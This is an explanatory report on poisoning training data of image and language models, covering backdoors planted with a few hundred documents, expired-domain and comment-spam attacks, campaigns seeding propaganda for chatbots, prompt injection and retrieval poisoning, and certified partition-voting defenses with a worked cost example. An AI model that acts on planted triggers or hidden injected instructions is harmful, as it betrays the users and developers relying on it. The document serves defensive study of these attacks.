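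These 250 documents would contain much less poisoned text than the 250 that planted the gibberish backdoor. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them come to about 9,400 words, compared with 420,000 tokens in the backdoor documents. It's unclear whether so little text could plant any backdoor.

The researchers also tested a milder goal, making a model favor one company over its rival, such as Citroën over Renault. With poison at 0.001% of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters favored the attacker's choice in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% without poison. After fine-tuning on clean data, the difference shrank from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. The poison amounted to about 520,000 tokens, or very roughly 10,000 comments. At the survival rates above, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 comments for that many to survive.

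Some developers also have a language model paraphrase web text before they train on it. In the researchers' test, paraphrasing preserved 65.3% of the claims about companies, but only 6.7% of the trigger strings and 1.2% of the gibberish. Paraphrasing would therefore be a strong obstacle to backdoors with artificial triggers but a weak one to propaganda.

These results are all simulated. The researchers posted comments only on their own test sites, real sites may block automated posting in ways that the archived pages don't show, and other developers filter data differently. The method can also rule out an attack. The researchers found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in the archived pages, so an attacker couldn't poison this kind of dataset by buying ads.

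### Real campaigns and demonstrations

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used the domain attack. In CC-3M, one domain had a new owner and different images, and the new owner was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, they found nothing malicious among the few thousand domains they sampled.

Since then, several groups have openly or secretly tried to influence what chatbots say. The largest plan on record is from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Russian company. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg investigation, leaked files from the agency describe a plan for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, with the stated purpose of swaying search engines and chatbots. The agency also built at least three imitations of Wikipedia, which their hosting company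 later blocked.

Smaller groups do the same for politics or profit. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, reported that a Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI had helped get a claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search results. The group had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, described peptide sellers who flooded a forum to influence AI answers.

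These were deliberate attacks, but none of the reports establishes that the material changed a model through its training data. Chatbots now search the web while they answer, and a false page can mislead them within hours of going up. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of answers on thinly covered topics, and attributes this to web search. Attackers can also poison the memory that an assistant keeps between conversations. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) cites a Microsoft finding that 31 companies had tried this within 60 days. A certificate for the training data does not cover web search or assistant memory.

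Demonstrations have gone further than the known attacks. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reported that the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, in about an hour for less than $100. She controlled the training herself, so the test doesn't show how much poisoned data an outsider could slip into someone else's dataset.

No training attack has been confirmed, but that is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a backdoor can go unnoticed. The campaigns show that some attackers can publish hundreds of thousands of pages. There is therefore little justification for a guarantee for web data that assumes only a few hundred poisoned samples.

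### Data from known contributors

Assuming a small poisoning budget is easier to justify when the developer knows who supplied each sample and limits how much each person can supply. Suppose 500 contractors label the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, 100 each. A dishonest contractor can flip at most 100 labels, so the median certificate of 392 label flips covers any three dishonest contractors, provided that they can't alter the images.

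Vetted fine-tuning data can work similarly. Ghitu and Wicker's tool-calling ensemble had a median radius of 249 insertions, which would cover a supplier who contributed up to 249 of the 50,000 examples. The limit on a supplier's contribution has to come from records of who wrote each example, because a reviewer vetting the data can miss poison that looks harmless, such as the one-word answer "Sure".

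User feedback is much harder to limit. A developer can cap ratings at ten per account, but someone with 300 free accounts can still submit 3,000. A preference-trained ensemble with 20 partitions can certify at most nine or ten changes, so the ten ratings from a single account could exceed that limit.

### Counting contributors instead of samples

If one person can supply thousands of samples, the number of samples is a poor measure of how difficult an attack is. A developer can keep each contributor's data together so that one contributor can affect only a few votes. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) calls this source-based learning and notes that security then depends on the fraction of malicious sources rather than the amount of poisoned data.

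The proofs barely change when the unit is a participant, as it already is in federated learning, where participants keep their own data. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) takes a majority vote among models trained on different groups of participants.

*Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021) trains 500 models, each on the data of 10 participants. With the MNIST images spread evenly over 1,000 participants, it certifies 88% accuracy when 20 of them are malicious. Those 20 hold about 1,200 images, or 2% of the data, and can change them in any way. The best MNIST certificate that counts individual images had a median of 509 images. Comparing the two figures somewhat overstates the advantage of counting participants, because the 1,200 images must all belong to the same 20 people. An attacker who could place one image with each of the 1,000 participants would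 corrupt every model.

The same idea would help against expired domains. If a hash of the domain name decides where an image goes, all the images on one domain land in the same partition, and buying that domain changes at most one vote. Domains typically cost about $10 a year, so $1,000 buys around 100 of them. An ensemble with 200 partitions of two million images each could in principle withstand that. If the attacker's budget were counted in images instead of domains, the ensemble would need hundreds of thousands of tiny partitions. In practice the partitions would be uneven, because some domains host far more images than others, and the ensemble still couldn't guarantee predictions where the vote was close.

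A guarantee per contributor depends on how well the developer can tell contributors apart. Developers can do this fairly well for contractors by using payroll records, but hardly at all for people who contribute through free accounts.

### Counting months instead of samples

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) lets the attacker poison any number of samples but limits when the attack can happen, because time is harder to fake. It assumes the attacker cannot backdate samples, and it uses two measures. Earliness is how long before the end of data collection the attack began, and duration is the time from the first poisoned sample to the last.

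Their defense trains one base model on each month's data and classifies headlines by a vote of the latest 24 models. Suppose 18 of them vote for "politics" and 6 for "travel". If the attack began seven months ago, it can have affected only the seven newest models. If the 17 older models favor "politics" by 13 to 4, then "politics" wins by at least 13 to 11 even if all seven newer models vote for "travel", however much data the attacker posted.

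A seven-month attack is more dangerous if it could have happened at any time. It might have hit seven consecutive models that all voted for "politics", and "travel" would then win by 13 to 11. Certificates for duration are therefore never longer than those for earliness.

Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 headlines from the news site HuffPost, using a model that sorted them into 41 categories. For a sizable share of the test headlines, the prediction provably withstood attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months ahead, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. HuffPost published about 2,700 headlines a month, so an attacker could have poisoned more than 20,000 of them in eight months. When the attack was measured in samples instead of time, the same ensemble could certify at most 12 insertions.

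News suits this defense unusually well. A model trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time, slightly more often than one trained on the latest twelve months, so splitting the data by month did little harm to accuracy. The defense would be weaker for a task that needs a year of training data, because one month of poison would then reach twelve base models. As with the tool-calling ensemble, the guarantee doesn't cover the pretrained model that all the base models share.

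The defense also depends on reliable dates. A newspaper controls its own publication dates, but someone who buys an expired domain today can replace an image that a dataset listed years ago, and the developer would need hashes to detect the replacement. Even with perfect dates, an attacker who posts for more than 12 months could control a majority of the 24 votes and defeat the defense.

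## What a certified result tells a deployer

A certified radius of $r$ on an input $x$ means that the system would still give $x$ the same answer if the developer retrained it with the same procedure after any combination of up to $r$ insertions and deletions in the training set. If the method estimates the vote from a random sample of models, as bagging does, there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong.

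To conclude anything about an attacker, the deployer also needs a limit on how many samples the attacker changed, which the proof can't provide. The conclusion also depends on how the developer trained and deployed the system, and the guarantee is easy to break by accident.

### When the guarantee applies

The deployed system has to be the certified ensemble, which is slow to run. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that an ensemble of 16 ImageNet models took 119 seconds to classify 50,000 photographs on one GPU, compared with 15 seconds for a single model. Training the ensemble was faster, at 2.9 hours against 5.3, because it used narrower networks for the smaller partitions. A developer might therefore train one fast model to imitate the ensemble's answers and deploy that instead. That model would have no certificate, because poison that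 changes even a few of the answers it learns from could change its behavior on any input.

Compressing a model can cause the same problem. NIST warns that attackers can exploit common methods of storing a model's parameters at lower precision to make a model that seems harmless before compression but behaves harmfully afterwards. A developer who computes the radii first and compresses the base models later has certified a different system from the one they deploy. The proof still works if the developer compresses each base model separately and then counts the votes of the compressed models.

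Training also has to confine each sample's influence to its own partition. Levine and Feizi adapted published code that rescaled images using constants computed from the whole training set. One inserted image would have slightly shifted the constants for every base model, so the proof would no longer have limited the attacker to one vote. Levine and Feizi therefore computed the constants separately for each partition.

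Training a language model involves more shared steps of this kind. Developers usually build the tokenizer from a sample of the whole corpus. They also remove near-duplicates, so inserting one document could remove a clean document from another partition and change two votes. Inserting one document could also change whether a filter for statistical outliers discards many others. To keep the proof valid, developers can clean each partition separately or use rules that depend only on the document being checked.

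The unit of the budget has to match what the attacker can change. A certificate for 392 label flips does not protect against someone who uploads images, and a certificate against test-time attacks may not cover changes to the training data. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, attacked image classifiers that were certified against small changes to the test image. They made faint changes to the training images of one class and left the labels alone, which reduced the average certified radius for that class by more than 30%. The smaller radii were still valid for the poisoned models, but they covered only changes to test images, so they gave no protection against the poisoning.

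Finally, everything that the base models share has to be clean. Suppose a company fine-tunes 500 copies of a downloaded chat model that already contains a backdoor. When the trigger appears, all 500 copies may choose the attacker's tool, and the wrong choice would have nearly the largest possible radius. NIST cites research in which backdoors in pretrained models survived fine-tuning and safety training. The shared feature extractor in the label-flip defense has to be clean too, so the developer can't let outsiders add images to the extractor's training set.

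### Attacks outside the guarantee

Even when all these conditions hold, a certified answer can be wrong. If an error appears throughout the clean data, most of the base models will learn it and vote for it by a wide margin.

Certificates against poisoning don't cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as an email. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. The certificate treats the email as a fixed input, so if every base model follows the hidden instructions, the harmful answer will have a large radius. NIST also describes an attack that needs only one malicious document in a database the model consults when it answers. This attack changes no training samples, so a radius of 249 is irrelevant. Defending against it requires a different guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker describe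 a method that has the model answer from each retrieved document separately and then combines the answers, so that a few bad documents have limited influence.

Someone who can edit the trained models doesn't need to poison the data. In an ensemble of 50, an insider could replace 26 base models, or just change the program that counts the votes. The developer can guard against this with access controls and signed model files.

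The certificate guarantees nothing against a poisoning attack larger than its radius, but such an attack may still fail, as the one-pixel backdoor on ImageNet did.

### What it would take to certify 250 documents

Since 250 documents were enough to backdoor every model size that Souly and colleagues tested, a developer might want to certify a language model against 250 inserted documents. With partition voting, this takes at least 500 base models, because the radius can't exceed half the number of votes. All 500 would have to agree, and the developer would need a 501st if the attacker's answer won ties. If the attacker could replace documents instead of adding them, the number of base models would double.

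The largest model in those experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that text 500 ways leaves 520 million tokens for each base model. At 20 tokens per parameter, this is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, one twenty-third the size of the smallest model in the experiments. The 500 models would have 13 billion parameters in total, so running them all would take about as much computation as running the single large model. But together they would be much less capable, because voting can't add knowledge or skills that none of the base models has. The developer could train larger base models by repeating the text, but each would still learn from only 520 million distinct tokens.

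Base models rarely all agree. If the winner leads by only 50 percentage points, the developer needs 1,000 base models. The table also shows this calculation for 11 trillion tokens, which NIST gives as an estimate of what a model with 520 billion parameters needs.

| Training text | Winner's lead | Base models needed | Tokens per base model | Parameters per base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 billion tokens | 100 points | 500 | 520 million | 26 million |
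| 260 billion tokens | 50 points | 1,000 | 260 million | 13 million |
| 11 trillion tokens | 100 points | 500 | 22 billion | 1.1 billion |
| 11 trillion tokens | 50 points | 1,000 | 11 billion | 550 million |

If attackers need about the same number of documents regardless of the corpus's size, certifying against that number becomes more practical as the corpus grows. A base model with 1.1 billion parameters can write coherent text, which a 26-million-parameter model can barely do. The 1.1-billion-parameter model would still be about 500 times smaller than the single model the developer could have trained on the same text. Souly and colleagues point out that a larger corpus gives attackers more places to insert documents, and attackers on the open web can already place far more than 250.

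Fine-tuning avoids most of this problem, as in the tool-calling ensemble of 500 models, because the base models keep what they learned in pretraining. Ghitu and Wicker's certificates also suggest that fine-tuning on example answers is substantially more stable than training on human preferences. In pretraining, the developer would get a weak model with a certified radius that is probably too small. The radius may be large enough in fine-tuning if the pretrained model is clean, the fine-tuning data is vetted, and the developer can limit what each person contributes.

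### Whether a certificate makes a model secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness, as researchers now study it, doesn't deliver security. They warn that certificates can be security theater, because users expect more from a "guaranteed" model than the mathematics provides. They also say practitioners lack clear criteria for judging a certification scheme. A buyer told that a classifier has a median radius of 20, for example, can't tell whether 20 is enough.

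One of their arguments applies directly to poisoning. A certificate can show that an answer is stable, but not whether the answer is correct or an attacker has already changed it, as in the earlier example of a stop sign and 250 poisoned images.

Several of Cullen and colleagues' other arguments concern only test-time attacks, and they acknowledge that their definitions lean toward such attacks. One is that an attacker may measure changes to an image differently from the certificate. Another is that rotating or shifting an image changes so many pixels that it falls outside the certified distance, although a person would see the same object. Neither problem arises for partition voting, because its certificates place no limit on what the attacker puts into a poisoned sample. Certificates that rely on noise have a version of the first problem, because they limit how much the attacker may change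 each training image.

Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers, who can use the radius to rule out changes that are too small to work. This is mainly a test-time problem too, but it could affect a developer who retrains regularly. If the developer publishes the radii for this month's model, an attacker can look up which predictions have the smallest radii before poisoning next month's data.

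The case for certificates starts with the poor record of defenses without proofs. NIST reports that researchers defeated 13 published defenses against test-time attacks by tailoring attacks to them. It also reports that some poison filters failed against backdoors in malware classifiers when the poisoned samples kept their correct labels. One reason Wang and colleagues give for wanting proofs is that someone may yet develop stronger poisoning attacks that adapt to the defense.

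A valid proof already allows for attacks that nobody has invented yet. This matters because a failed attack can make a vulnerable network look safe. Mehra and colleagues first used poison designed for ordinary training, which cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on the target class from 92.7% to 0.4%. A network trained on noisy images seemed immune to the same poison, with 88.4% accuracy against 88.8% on clean data. Their attack with the 30% reduction worked because they had designed it against training on noisy images.

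Ensembles often resist much larger attacks than their certificates cover, but a deployer shouldn't count on this against an attacker who designs the attack around the ensemble's vote.

A certified radius can settle a narrow question, such as whether one dishonest supplier could have changed a particular answer, but Cullen and colleagues are right that it doesn't make a model secure. Whether it is worth having depends mostly on how much accuracy the model loses, since that loss affects the deployer every day even if no attack ever comes. The loss is a few percentage points on MNIST, but on ImageNet it was about two thirds of the correct answers, which few deployers would accept for a radius of at most 8.

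### What official guidance recommends

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning lists certified defenses among the ways to mitigate backdoors, and names Deep Partition Aggregation, Finite Aggregation, BagFlip and FCert. It says the results are "encouraging, but more research is needed", and that applying these defenses to very large models remains a challenge. It doesn't recommend a minimum certified radius, and deliberately leaves open how organizations should make decisions given the attacks and the limits of the defenses. Its more immediate advice is to control access to training data, verify downloads with hashes, record where data came from, and design applications on the assumption that the model may be untrustworthy.

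NSA's *AI Data Security* (May 2025) is joint guidance from agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends recording every change to the data in a log that nobody can edit afterwards, with a digital signature from whoever made the change. It also advises organizations that can't check web-crawled data properly to avoid using it for now.

Such a record complements a certificate because it can supply the missing limit on how many examples the attacker added. If an investigation finds that a stolen account added 12 examples, the developer can look up which answers have a radius of at least 12 and know that those examples can't have changed them.

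The guidance also tells organizations to consider requiring "formal certification" from suppliers of data and models. Here the term means a supplier's statement that its product is free of data known to be compromised, not a mathematical proof, and a model can have either one without the other.

NSA also recommends ensembles because poison may affect only some of the models. Partition voting uses the same idea, but its guarantee doesn't hold for an ensemble whose models all train on the same data. The guidance also recommends removing outliers and near-duplicates. This is sensible for an ordinary model, but it can invalidate a certified ensemble's proof unless the developer cleans each partition separately.

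Some of its other advice looks weak against backdoors. It suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples, but five months later Souly and colleagues reported that a hundredfold increase in clean fine-tuning data had little effect on their attack. It also suggests that sudden changes in a model's performance are a sign of an attack, while slow ones are more likely to come from changes in the input data, but a backdoored model's performance may not change at all until someone uses the trigger.

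### A worked decision

Suppose a mapping company uses photographs to keep a database of road signs up to date. Its training set has 39,209 photographs from 4,000 drivers on its payroll, each of whom contributed at most ten. Trusted staff labeled the photographs. The company's ordinary model is 98% accurate. The managers worry about a backdoor that makes the model misread stop signs with a certain sticker, causing those signs to be deleted from the map.

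Levine and Feizi's traffic-sign dataset is the same size. With 50 partitions, their ensemble was 89.2% accurate and had a median radius of 20. If the company's data behaved similarly, replacing the ordinary model would lower accuracy by about nine percentage points on every kind of sign, which is a large loss when the threat concerns only a few of them.

The company could instead keep the ordinary model and use the ensemble to check risky changes. Suppose the ordinary model proposes 2,000 changes a day that would delete a stop sign or raise a speed limit. Having people check them all at 50 cents each would cost $1,000 a day. The company instead accepts a change automatically only if the ensemble agrees and its prediction has a radius of at least 20.

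The company should assign photographs to partitions by driver, using a hash of the payroll number. Each driver can then affect only one vote, and a radius of 20 covers 20 dishonest drivers, whatever they do to their own photographs. If it assigned each photograph separately, two drivers who added ten poisoned photographs each could use up the same budget. The base models should also start from random parameters rather than a shared downloaded model, which an outsider could have poisoned. At the speed Levine and Feizi report, training all 50 would take about 2.2 hours on one GPU.

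In their tests, the ensemble gave the right answer with a radius of at least 20 for about half of the photographs. At that rate, people would check about 1,000 changes a day instead of 2,000, which would save $500 a day, or about $180,000 a year. The real saving would probably be smaller, because many photographs that seem to contradict the map are blurred or obstructed, and the vote on those is likely to be close. If the company planned for only five dishonest drivers, it could accept more changes automatically. The ensemble's answer would then be correct and certified for between 50% and 89% of the photographs.

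If at most 20 drivers are dishonest, every answer that passes the check is the one the ensemble would have given after clean training. Poison can still narrow the vote margins and send more changes to the human checkers, so the company should investigate if their workload suddenly rises.

A sticker might still fool the ensemble even without poisoning, so the company should test it on signs with stickers and other damage. A poisoned ordinary model could also miss a newly installed stop sign, and the photograph would never reach the ensemble because the model hadn't proposed a risky change. To catch such omissions, the company could have people check a random sample of the photographs that don't reach the ensemble.

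The ensemble is worth building here if it costs less to build and maintain than it saves on checking. If there were only 100 risky changes a day, it would save about $25 a day, so the company would do better to have people check them all.
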